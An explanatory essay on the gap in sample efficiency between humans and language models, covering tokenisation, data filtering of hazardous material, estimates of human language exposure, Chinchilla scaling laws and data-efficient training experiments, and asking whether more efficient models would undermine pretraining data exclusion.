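# The gap in sample efficiency between humans and language models, and what closing it would mean for keeping hazardous material out of training data

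## Sample efficiency and data exclusion: the basic ideas

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, are less sample-efficient than people. They are trained on far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime before they reach comparable competence.

This weakness can help some developers keep their models from learning dangerous subjects, such as how to make biological weapons. They remove text on those subjects from the training data. They never find all of it, but the method can still work because a model that needs a great deal of text to learn a subject will learn little from the few pages they miss. A model that learned as readily as a good student might learn a lot from those pages.

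### How a language model learns

A language model handles text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the examples of "apple", which is one token, and "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a textbook of 100,000 words would be roughly 133,000 tokens. The ratio varies between languages and between models.

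Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers (billions or more in current models) that start out random and change during training. For each token in the training text, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The error is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss is the average error over many tokens, and lower is better. After each batch of text, the training procedure calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, a set of directions known as the gradient, and adjusts the parameters slightly in those directions.

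Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process, in which the model trains on a corpus that may run to trillions of tokens. It also takes the most computation, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies fine-tune a model to make it answer questions politely and decline some of them, but anyone with a copy of the parameters can fine-tune it to teach it something new. In-context learning lets a model use new material without any training. The user puts the material into the prompt, and the model draws on it in its answer while the parameters stay the same.

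### Efficient at what, and starting from where?

Sample efficiency is better understood as a relation between data and performance than as a trait of the learner, and a precise definition has to specify the performance first. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, compare methods of choosing training examples. For each method they define N(τ), the smallest number of examples with which the trained model's expected performance reaches a target level τ. One method is more efficient than another at level τ if its N(τ) is smaller.

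The definition applies to any two learners, but which one is more efficient can depend on the target. Suppose one student passes an easy chemistry test after ten chapters but never passes the hard one, while another needs twenty chapters for the easy test and fifty for the hard one. The first student is more efficient on the easy test, and the second is more efficient on the hard one. The data multiplier, which measures how much data an improved training method saves, can also depend on the target. If the standard method needs 100 million tokens to reach a certain loss and the improved one needs 20 million, the multiplier is 5 at that loss, but it may be different at another.

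Models also don't usually learn a fact at a single moment. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) studies how models learn facts such as the capital of a country. The researchers note that a model may answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later, and that it can sometimes guess a fact from related facts. They therefore treat sample efficiency as a curve that shows how the probability of a correct answer changes with the number of times the fact appeared in the training text. The curve rises faster for a more efficient model.

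Where the curve starts depends on what the learner already knows. An adult opening a first book on tax law already knows the language, arithmetic and roughly what a company is, while a network with random parameters starts with none of this. The LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* calls sample efficiency poorly defined until one specifies this prior knowledge. The same network can look far more efficient when it is adapted from a strong base than when it is trained from scratch.

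We therefore need to distinguish between the amount of data a learner needs to become generally competent from scratch and the amount an already trained learner needs to master one more subject. Efficiency in the second sense is called marginal sample efficiency.

People disagree about how good models are at the second task. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that they are bad at it too. Even if we discount the huge pretraining corpus as the model's substitute for evolution, he argues, a pretrained model needs examples from hundreds of experts for each skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. The LessWrong essay gives evidence for the opposite view, observing that a leading model often picks up a novel notation from a single example and can use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after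 reading the documentation once. Both accounts can be right, because a good part of the dispute is about τ. Following a notation for the length of a conversation is a much lower target than professional competence. The model also does this in context, while Patel has in mind skills that training must build into the parameters.

For keeping a subject out of a model, the marginal figure, meaning how much text the model needs to learn one more subject, matters more. Well before the end of pretraining, a filtered model has learned from a wide range of the text the developer left in. If the missing subject is the weaponisation of pathogens, the model has ordinary microbiology to build on. It already has this background when it encounters most stray text on the missing subject, and when someone supplies such text after release, by fine-tuning or in a prompt. Stray text is scattered through the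 corpus, so the model encounters some of it early, when it has learned little, but a cautious developer would assume that the background is already there. A model might need trillions of tokens for general training and only a few thousand pages for one more subject, in which case the gap in sample efficiency between humans and models would offer little protection.

### How data exclusion works

Data exclusion means keeping chosen material out of the training corpus so that the model does not learn it. The subject that the developer wants to keep out is the target domain, and the subjects that the model should still learn form the retained domain. (Much of the research literature speaks of "forget" and "retain" sets, although a model cannot forget what it never learned.)

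Developers intervene this early because later remedies are weak. They can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the parameters, and determined users find prompts that get round the refusal. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and fine-tune the refusals away.

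*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic procedure, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores every document in the corpus for harmfulness. The developer drops every document that scores above a threshold it chooses, then pretrains a new model from scratch on the rest.

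The classifier has to process the whole corpus, so its design depends partly on how much compute it needs. Chen and colleagues judged that their most accurate classifier, a large model working from written instructions, needed too much compute, so they used a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the task. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) reduce the classifier's workload by first checking each document against a list of suspect keywords and passing on only those that contain two or more. Keywords alone would be a crude filter. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that whether "virus" belongs to virology or to computer security depends entirely on the words around it.

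Developers can filter training data by token as well as by document. Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless pages, so a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the page or keep the passage. Rathi and Radford score individual tokens and describe two ways to handle those that are flagged. In loss masking, the model still sees the token as context for what follows but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the surrounding sentence intact, but the model may still learn something from the flagged token as context. Removal avoids that risk but leaves gaps in the text.

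Whatever the unit, a classifier selects text about the target domain as a proxy for what the developer cares about, which is text that makes the model more capable in that domain. Rathi and Radford note that the two can differ. Some passages may improve the model's capability a good deal without looking relevant.

### What gets through

Three quantities describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the target material that the filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed material that is target material. The residue is the target material left in the corpus after filtering.

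In an invented corpus of one million documents, 1,000 deal with the target domain. At a moderate threshold, the filter removes 1,500 documents, of which 950 are on target and 550 are harmless. Recall is 95 per cent, precision is about 63 per cent, and the residue is 50 documents. If the developer lowers the threshold so that the filter removes 4,000 documents, 990 of them on target, recall rises to 99 per cent and the residue falls to 10 documents, but precision drops to about 25 per cent and the number of harmless documents lost rises to 3,010. The harmless documents lost tend to be on subjects close to the target domain. For a filter aimed at biological weapons, they would include a lot of ordinary biology that the developer wants the model to know.

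Recall and precision measure how well the filter works, but not what the model has learned. To measure that, researchers give the model test questions on the target domain or compute its loss on text from that domain. Rathi and Radford convert this loss into a compute slowdown, the factor by which filtering increases the computation needed to reach the same loss. At a slowdown of 10, a model trained on unfiltered text needs only a tenth of the computation, while a slowdown of 1 means that filtering had no effect.

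### The question of better learners

A filter works only if it leaves fewer target documents in the corpus than the model needs to learn the subject. In the example, the moderate setting left 50. If the model needs 500 to become competent, the filter has a wide margin. If a later model needs only 40, the same filter fails, even though its recall is still 95 per cent. The stricter setting would still work for that model, though it removes more harmless documents, but neither setting would work for a model that needed only five. More sample-efficient models may therefore require better filters. Recall alone does not determine how many target documents remain. If the corpus doubles in size with the same mix of text, a filter with the same recall leaves twice as many.

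The amount of text a model "needs" to learn a subject is hard to specify. Because learning is gradual, the developer has to decide what level of competence would be dangerous for the comparison to be meaningful. Documents also differ in how much they teach, and one detailed laboratory protocol may teach more than fifty news reports that mention the pathogen. The model may even be able to infer part of the subject from the retained domain, which leaves less for it to learn from the stray text.

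Greater sample efficiency also helps the developer. Rathi and Radford expect that a large enough model can learn the retained domain from what an aggressive filter leaves of it. If so, false alarms do less harm, and the developer can set a lower threshold. Whether this benefit keeps up with the shrinking tolerance for residue depends on how fast each changes, which can't be determined from the definitions alone.

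Researchers who work on exclusion have raised this problem. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn that as larger models become more sample-efficient, even small amounts of mislabelled text could produce dangerous capabilities. This is one reason they pursue gradient routing, a training method that confines the effect of chosen material to one part of the model, which the developer can later remove. Rathi and Radford say that exclusion might become more effective as models grow, then less effective past some size. Casper and colleagues write that it is "unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models require increasingly extensive filtering".

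## How much language people and models take in

By the age of 20, a person who hears a lot of talk and reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, roughly 60,000 times as many. Other choices of person and model give ratios from about a thousand to nearly a million. The count is fairly uncontroversial, but researchers disagree about what it means, because people also learn by looking and touching, inherit something from evolution, and already know a great deal when they start on a new subject.

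### The count

Nobody can record everything a person hears, so researchers extrapolate from samples. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the upper end of what a child hears at about a million words a month, which is roughly 33,000 a day, or 2,000 per waking hour. At that rate, a person hears more than 200 million words by the age of 20. A keen reader adds about 10 million words a year for ten to fifteen years, which brings the upper bound to 400 million. Children who grow up with much less talk around them may hear a tenth as much, yet they can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank's lower bound for a 20-year-old who doesn't read is 30 million words.

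In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate that American children take in fewer than 100 million words by the onset of adolescence. The same researchers organise the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on 100 million words or fewer. This limit is generous, since the recordings it is based on picked up only a few million adult words a year around very young children.

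In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour and estimates about 200 million tokens by adulthood. At that rate, 16 waking hours a day for 18 years gives 210 million words, so his figure is a count of words, equivalent to about 280 million tokens. His hourly rate matches Frank's upper bound for speech, so it is high for many children.

*How Many Words Do We Know* warns that although corpora of hundreds of billions of words exist, no one could read one in a lifetime. Even someone who read 300 words a minute for sixteen hours a day, every day for 60 years, would finish only about 6 billion words.

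Frank reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on 500 billion tokens, and Wilcox and colleagues give a figure of up to 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. Thinking Machines, an AI company, pretrained its 2026 model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, but these include images, audio and video as well as text. Patel says frontier models in general are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. The table converts tokens to words at three quarters of a word per token.

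| Person | Words taken in | GPT-3 (375 billion words) took in | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (25 trillion words) took in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen reader aged 20 (Frank's upper bound) | 400 million | 940 times as much | 62,000 times as much |
| Adult of 18 at Patel's hourly rate | 210 million | 1,800 times | 120,000 times |
| American child entering adolescence | under 100 million | over 3,700 times | over 240,000 times |
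| Adult of 20 who heard little language (Frank's lower bound) | 30 million | 12,500 times | 825,000 times |

Most of the spread in the ratios comes from the choice of model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training corpus is 66 times the size of GPT-3's, while the highest word count for a person in the table is only 13 times the lowest. Frank's summary, a gap of three to five orders of magnitude, is based on models from 2023 and earlier. Patel's "close to a million fold" requires a corpus near the top of his range, since 200 trillion tokens divided by 200 million is a million, while 10 trillion would give only 50,000. Converting tokens to words changes the result by a third at most. Corpora also contain material that few children encounter, such as computer code, which made up 17 per cent of Llama 3's training text, but removing the code would barely change a ratio this large.

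These ratios compare how much language people and models take in. They don't measure relative sample efficiency, because people and models end up with different abilities. No individual knows as many facts as a large model. Even the models of 2022 did better than people at next-token prediction, the pretraining task, so no amount of reading would bring a person to a model's loss. People have the advantage on other measures. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. More of this text improved the models' grammar acceptably, but it helped less with meaning and knowledge of the world than synthetic text did. Frank suspects that part of the gap comes from testing, because researchers give models hard reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He expects some gap to remain under fairer tests,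 because adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having seen far less text.

### Sight, sound and touch

A child who hears the word "dog" is often looking at one. If that experience counts as training data, the child takes in much more data than a word count includes.

In the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Samuel Knoche tries to estimate how much more data a child receives through the eyes than a language model's training text contains. He starts from a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, would deliver more than a million gigabytes to a four-year-old over 16,000 waking hours. That is 57 times the storage size of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Knoche thinks this is too high, because measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre,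 an eighth of LeCun's figure, and because the two eyes see much the same scene. His revised rate is 1.2 × 10⁷ bits a second for both eyes together, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 2 × 10⁸ seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits of information per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The child's eyes would therefore have delivered 15 times as much information as the corpus contains.

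Patel puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a frontier corpus. At 4 bits per token, Knoche's figure would be 600 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times Patel's. Knoche counts the signals that leave the retina, while Patel's figure is closer to what a model would need to represent the scene. At 100 billion tokens over 18 years, that is about 260 for each waking second. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and artificial networks, supports the smaller kind of estimate, on the grounds that most of what reaches the eye from one moment to the next is predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen, and that an image contains a few hundred or a few thousand tokens' worth of information. Knoche acknowledges that his figure still contains some of this redundancy.

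Patel also replies that people blind from birth lack most of this input but have normal general intelligence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who focuses on the brain's algorithms, makes the same argument and adds that this is true of deafblind people too. If the volume of sensory data explained human learning, blind people should learn far less readily than they do.

How much this proves depends on what share of the data is visual. Byrnes believes it is over 99 per cent, though he says he hasn't double-checked. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch and the body's sense of its own position would roughly double his visual total, in which case a blind child loses only about half. On either figure, the argument shows that a person can become generally intelligent without sight, but not that a learner could do so from text alone, because a blind child still handles objects, moves among them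 and hears people name them. Patel also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, but he gives no count, and a child in a signing family may see a great deal of language.

Byrnes points out that if the comparison counts what humans see, it should also count the images and video in a model's training data. According to the essay on catapulting, adding such data has so far produced no major change in how quickly models improve with more training.

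### Evolution

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas a network starts from random parameters. Some people therefore treat evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining and say a fair comparison would include it.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, compared with terabytes for a frontier model. Even that is too high. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters and takes two bits to store, so the whole genome fits into 0.75 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which occupy 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. That is about a thousand times as much, and only part of the genome affects the brain, so evolution can't have passed down anything like a set of trained parameters.

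Evolution could have handed down a good way of learning. Frank mentions two possibilities that would take little information to specify: an inborn grasp of objects and agents, or a brain structure that acquires such ideas quickly. Patel suspects that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning tries to reduce. Knoche considers inherited rewards such as curiosity. A reward for reaching unfamiliar situations is simple to specify, and Knoche credits such rewards with helping the Agent57 program beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a benchmark, including some in which points are so rare that earlier programs learned almost nothing.

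If this is right, evolution explains the gap but doesn't make it smaller. People would still learn more from each word or each hour, because they inherited a better learning method. Engineers might find or copy a method that fits into a few hundred megabytes, but they couldn't do that with a billion years of stored experience. This explanation is therefore more worrying for data exclusion than one based on stored experience.

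### Prior knowledge

Much of what looks like fast learning is knowledge the learner already had. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this by removing familiar cues from a simple platform game they had built. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a hostile creature, fetches a key and reaches a door. Each version had 120 players, who received no instructions. Players took 1.8 minutes on average to finish the original version.

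The researchers then redrew the game without changing its underlying structure. When plain blocks replaced the key, the spikes and the other objects, players needed 4.3 minutes. Misleading pictures, with ice cream and coins standing for the dangers, raised this to 6.1 minutes. Players needed 7.7 minutes when the researchers also scattered decoy blocks so that no object stood out. A version that hid all of these cues, along with the look of ladders and platforms, took 20 minutes, and the average player lost 40 lives. Many people gave up even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing, so the average probably understates the difficulty.

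For comparison, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, on a smaller game. People finished that game in about 3,000 key presses and the agent in about 4 million. When new textures hid the meaning of the objects, people needed 6,500 key presses, but the agent needed about as many as before because it had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. The agent slowed by nearly half when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, perhaps because its type of network is built to treat similar-looking things similarly.

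Knoche takes the experiment as evidence that comparisons between people and untrained networks are unfair. It is good evidence for that, and it also allows a rough guess at how unfair they are. On the small game the agent needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did, and after the textures were changed, about 600 times as many. Nobody tested people on a version of the small game with every cue hidden. If they had slowed down elevenfold, as they did on the large game, they would have needed 33,000 inputs, and the agent would still have needed more than 100 times as many. But those players would have kept their sense of gravity, their familiarity with arrow keys and the idea that a game has a goal, so prior knowledge also explains some of the remaining factor. The experiment can't show how much of the gap in language comes from prior knowledge, because nobody can hide from adults what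 they know about the world while they learn to read.

### Rehearsal and choice

People replay conversations in their heads, imagine how a meeting might go and reread favourite books, so hearing a word once may teach them as much as hearing it many times would without this repetition.

The comparison depends partly on how repetition is counted. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the size of a text from the exposure to it. Reading a thousand-word article ten times uses one article but gives ten thousand words of exposure. The human totals above count exposure, so a story that a parent reads aloud on a hundred evenings is counted a hundred times. The totals therefore already include rehearsal out loud or on the page, and omit only silent rehearsal.

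Artificial systems show that silent rehearsal can help a great deal. Knoche describes EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns a model of how a game behaves, plans moves inside that model and goes back over old experience. With about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beats the human score on 15. It fails badly on games that call for long exploration, such as Private Eye, where it scores 100 against a human score of about 70,000.

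Byrnes thinks imagined practice should be counted along with real experience. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules and had simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, he would still want to know about all 40 million. He adds that a person replaying a memory is mostly not attending to anything else, so rehearsal replaces new experience and can't add much to the total. Another commenter asked whether the rehearsal might be subconscious and run orders of magnitude faster than life. Rehearsal alone would need something like that to cover a ratio of 100,000, because a person would have to go over every word 100,000 times. Byrnes finds such fast, subconscious rehearsal implausible but doesn't say why.

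Byrnes's way of counting, which includes all practice wherever it takes place, seems right for comparing brains with programs. For keeping hazardous material out of training data, the important count is how many distinct documents about the target domain a model needs. Someone who fine-tunes a model on fifty leftover documents can repeat them as often as the computing budget allows, which makes those documents more dangerous.

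Children can also choose what to learn about and ask when they don't understand, whereas a model in pretraining is given whatever text comes next. Frank lists this kind of interaction among his explanations. According to the essay on catapulting, this advantage could in theory account for the whole gap, but the choices children actually make look unimpressive, since many will watch the same video hundreds of times if allowed.

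### The dispute over what remains

Knoche concludes that most of the gap disappears once these factors are separated. He attributes the rest to components that researchers already know about in outline, such as learned world models for planning, replay of old experience and a way to keep learning after release. He also thinks brains benefit from their size, since they have perhaps fifteen times as many connections as the largest models have parameters. Patel argues from published scaling laws that size alone can't close the gap. Nearly all of these remedies improve sample efficiency by using more computation.

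Byrnes believes the brain is much more sample-efficient than any existing deep learning method. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with the huge mileage behind a self-driving car, because the teenager has lived for 18 years. He proposes an equal comparison, in which a general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years of video, books and virtual environments, then 30 hours of lessons in a real car. If any existing algorithm could learn to drive that way, he argues, somebody would have done it, since it would be far easier than what the car companies have had to do.

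Knoche answers that such a system might be too big for the computer in a car, an objection Byrnes had already rejected. Knoche gives a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, with a few additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though he admits that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. Byrnes's test is the fairer comparison because it lets both learners use what they learned beforehand. But his argument rests on nobody having built the system, which is weak evidence if nobody has seriously tried at the necessary scale.

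By this stage Byrnes and Knoche agree that something is missing and that researchers may find it, but they disagree about how much computation would then be needed. Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, mainly because of how much computation he thinks the brain does. Knoche thinks training would take at least a thousand times more computation than such a card can supply. If Knoche is right, models that learn a subject from very little text will at first belong to developers with large computing budgets, and governments could keep track of them. If Byrnes is right, a person with a good home computer might eventually be able to train such a model on a hazardous textbook.

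### Learning one more thing

None of these totals measures marginal sample efficiency. Patel's evidence that it is low in models comes from the industry that sells training data. For each skill, hundreds of experts produce sample answers, marking schemes and written-out reasoning. The job advertisements are very specific. One asks for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and another asks for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings. During reinforcement learning, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

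Knoche's evidence, such as the notation learned from a single example, comes from models in use. He adds that a leading model also adopts the conventions of a codebase it has never seen within a session. He attributes this to attention, the mechanism through which a model relates each token to the ones before it. As the text passes through the network, attention changes the model's internal state until that state encodes something that solves the new task. The model keeps none of this when the conversation ends.

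A model can learn quickly from text in its prompt even if it learns slowly in training. If a programmer pastes the manual of an unfamiliar programming language into the prompt, the model may write short programs in that language straight away. But a company that wants the model to write large, dependable programs in the language, for any customer and without the manual, has to change the model's parameters, which may take thousands of examples.

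Neither kind of evidence shows the least data a model needs to learn a skill. Companies buy expert data because more of it keeps improving a product, and Knoche notes that they have had little economic reason to find out how little would be enough. The figure of hundreds of experts per skill therefore probably reflects what developers pay for rather than what a model needs. Knoche himself reports no success rates.

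Models can also memorise a text much more quickly than they learn to use it. According to the essay on catapulting, models such as GPT-3 can memorise whole pages after training on them once. Such a model might need many examples to become a competent chemist but only one to reproduce a recipe. For some hazardous material, the recipe may be what a developer most wants to keep out of the training data.

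## How computation can replace data in training

A developer that is short of text can partly compensate with more computation. It can train a larger model, train on the same text many times, combine the predictions of several models, or have a model write more training text. One recipe from June 2026 achieves with 100 million tokens what a standard method achieves with about 1.3 billion, a data multiplier of about 13.

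### How far a larger model can go

Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, so the simplest way to save data is to add parameters. How much this can save depends on how loss varies with size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

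L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is that due to limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions.

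Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model means less text. A model is compute-optimal if no other division of the same budget would give a lower loss. Suppose the developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and trains it on 1 per cent less text. The size term shrinks by about α per cent of itself, and the data term grows by about β per cent of itself. At the optimum the two changes cancel:

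α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term. Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term can grow to take its place without raising the loss. If D′ is the amount of text the unlimited model needs, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

and so

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving depends only on the two exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues give α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the data requirement falls by a factor of about 8.5. This calculation underlies the claim in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that unlimited model size would reduce the data requirement only about tenfold.

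The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure and found that the formula fitted them badly, partly because β had been rounded from 0.2849 for publication. The numerical search for the best constants had also stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The refit gives α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, for a saving of about 7.1. Each exponent has a standard error of about 0.02, and moving both by that much in either direction gives savings between 6.4 and 8.0.

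Chinchilla itself makes a good example. It had 1.4 trillion training tokens, and with the refitted constants its loss comes to 1.82 for E, 0.081 for limited size and 0.075 for limited data. An infinitely large model could have a data term of 0.157 and still match it, which would take about 190 billion tokens, 7.4 times fewer. (The figure is a little above 7.1 because Chinchilla is slightly smaller than the refit recommends.)

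Much of this saving comes from the first increases in model size. By the same formula, a model ten times the compute-optimal size needs 3.5 times less text, and one a hundred times the size needs 5.3 times less. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse counts as a parameter, a brain-sized model would be 20 times larger than a frontier model and would need about four times less text.

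The calculation assumes that the starting model is compute-optimal, which is often unrealistic. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this ratio is best only for the training budget. Developers often train a small model on much more text because it is cheaper to run. Such a model has a large size term, so enlarging it saves more data. For a model trained on 100 times the compute-optimal amount for its size, the formula gives a saving of about 140-fold with the original exponents and 180-fold with the refitted ones. Most of that saving comes from undoing the choice to train a small model on more text than a larger one would need.

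The formula also assumes that its two terms add, so that the loss from limited data is the same for a small model as for a huge one. Hoffmann and colleagues adopted this assumption on theoretical grounds. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their refit that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and the refit does worst on these runs. A model that keeps growing on a fixed text also has fewer and fewer tokens per parameter. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated to larger training budgets. The formula implies a saving of seven or eight times, but an actual model of enormous size might therefore save less.

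Finally, the constants come from one training recipe, which uses conventional settings and has the model go through most of its text about once. A better recipe could change them. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods with larger exponents.

### Getting more from the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the lowest loss a developer could reach with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. That much text is about 150 million words, somewhat less than a person hears by age 18 at Patel's rate.

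The researchers first tried repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both helped at first and then made results worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes through the text for each. The cause was overfitting, in which a model learns details specific to its training text, such as the exact wording of a page, that don't help it predict new text. At this scale, the gains from enlarging the model stopped well before the limit of the Chinchilla formula.

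The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Patterns that occur throughout the text are reinforced often enough to survive the shrinking, but a quirk of one page is reinforced only when the model trains on that page again, so it tends to fade. Developers typically set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times as high. With this change, performance kept improving with model size up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens.

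The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The models had the same design and training text but started from different random parameters and saw the documents in a different order. They made somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that when several clues in the data would each be enough to get most examples right, a single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones. Their tuning results fit this theory, since the models in the best ensembles each went over the text about twice as often as the best single model, with half the weight decay, and so overfitted a little. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

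| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data multiplier at that loss | Multiplier of the best model or ensemble actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger models | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| The same with strong weight decay | 3.43 (estimated) | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| The same with ensembles as well | 3.17 (estimated) | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The headline multiplier of 5.17 relies on two extrapolations, first to infinitely many models in the ensemble and then to infinitely large ones. The figure of 3.75 is more reliable because it comes from five models of 1.4 billion parameters that the researchers trained.

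Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every model in it has to process every prompt. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this computation through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They generated text without any prompt from an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model's loss was 3.36, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size, so it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain over the single model. A single model can also be distilled into a new model of the same size, and the student ends up better than its teacher even though no new information about the world has been added. One explanation is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start,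 which would make self-distillation an implicit form of ensembling.

Distillation makes the method more worrying for data exclusion because the finished model can be small enough to run with little compute, even though the computation has to be available during training.

### Learning mathematics from less text

Kim and colleagues also tested an already trained model, which comes closer to measuring marginal sample efficiency. They continued pretraining Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token dataset of mathematical text. The table shows the model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks.

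| Training on mathematical text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repetition | 35.8% |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble did better than a model trained on the whole dataset of 73 billion tokens, which Kim and colleagues report as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. However, the large run used the default settings, which were clearly poor for the smaller dataset. Smaller batches, which let the model adjust its parameters after reading less text, were alone enough to raise the score there by almost 4 points. With equally careful tuning, the large run might also have scored higher, which would lower the multiplier. Strong weight decay, the main improvement in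 training from scratch, didn't help here.

The experiment still shows that a developer can teach an existing model a subject with much less text than the usual procedure requires. But 4 billion tokens is equivalent to about 30,000 textbooks of 100,000 words each, so the improved procedure is far from teaching a model a subject from a single textbook.

### The Slowrun experiments

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open challenge that allows only 100 million tokens of web text but sets no limit on computation. By March 2026, an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each performed as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

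In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised this factor to 12.9. The starting point was an ensemble of eight models that each made 32 passes over the text, or 256 in total. The ensemble already achieved a factor of about 10, but training every model from scratch took a lot of computation. *q0* trains only a few models and saves many versions of each during training.

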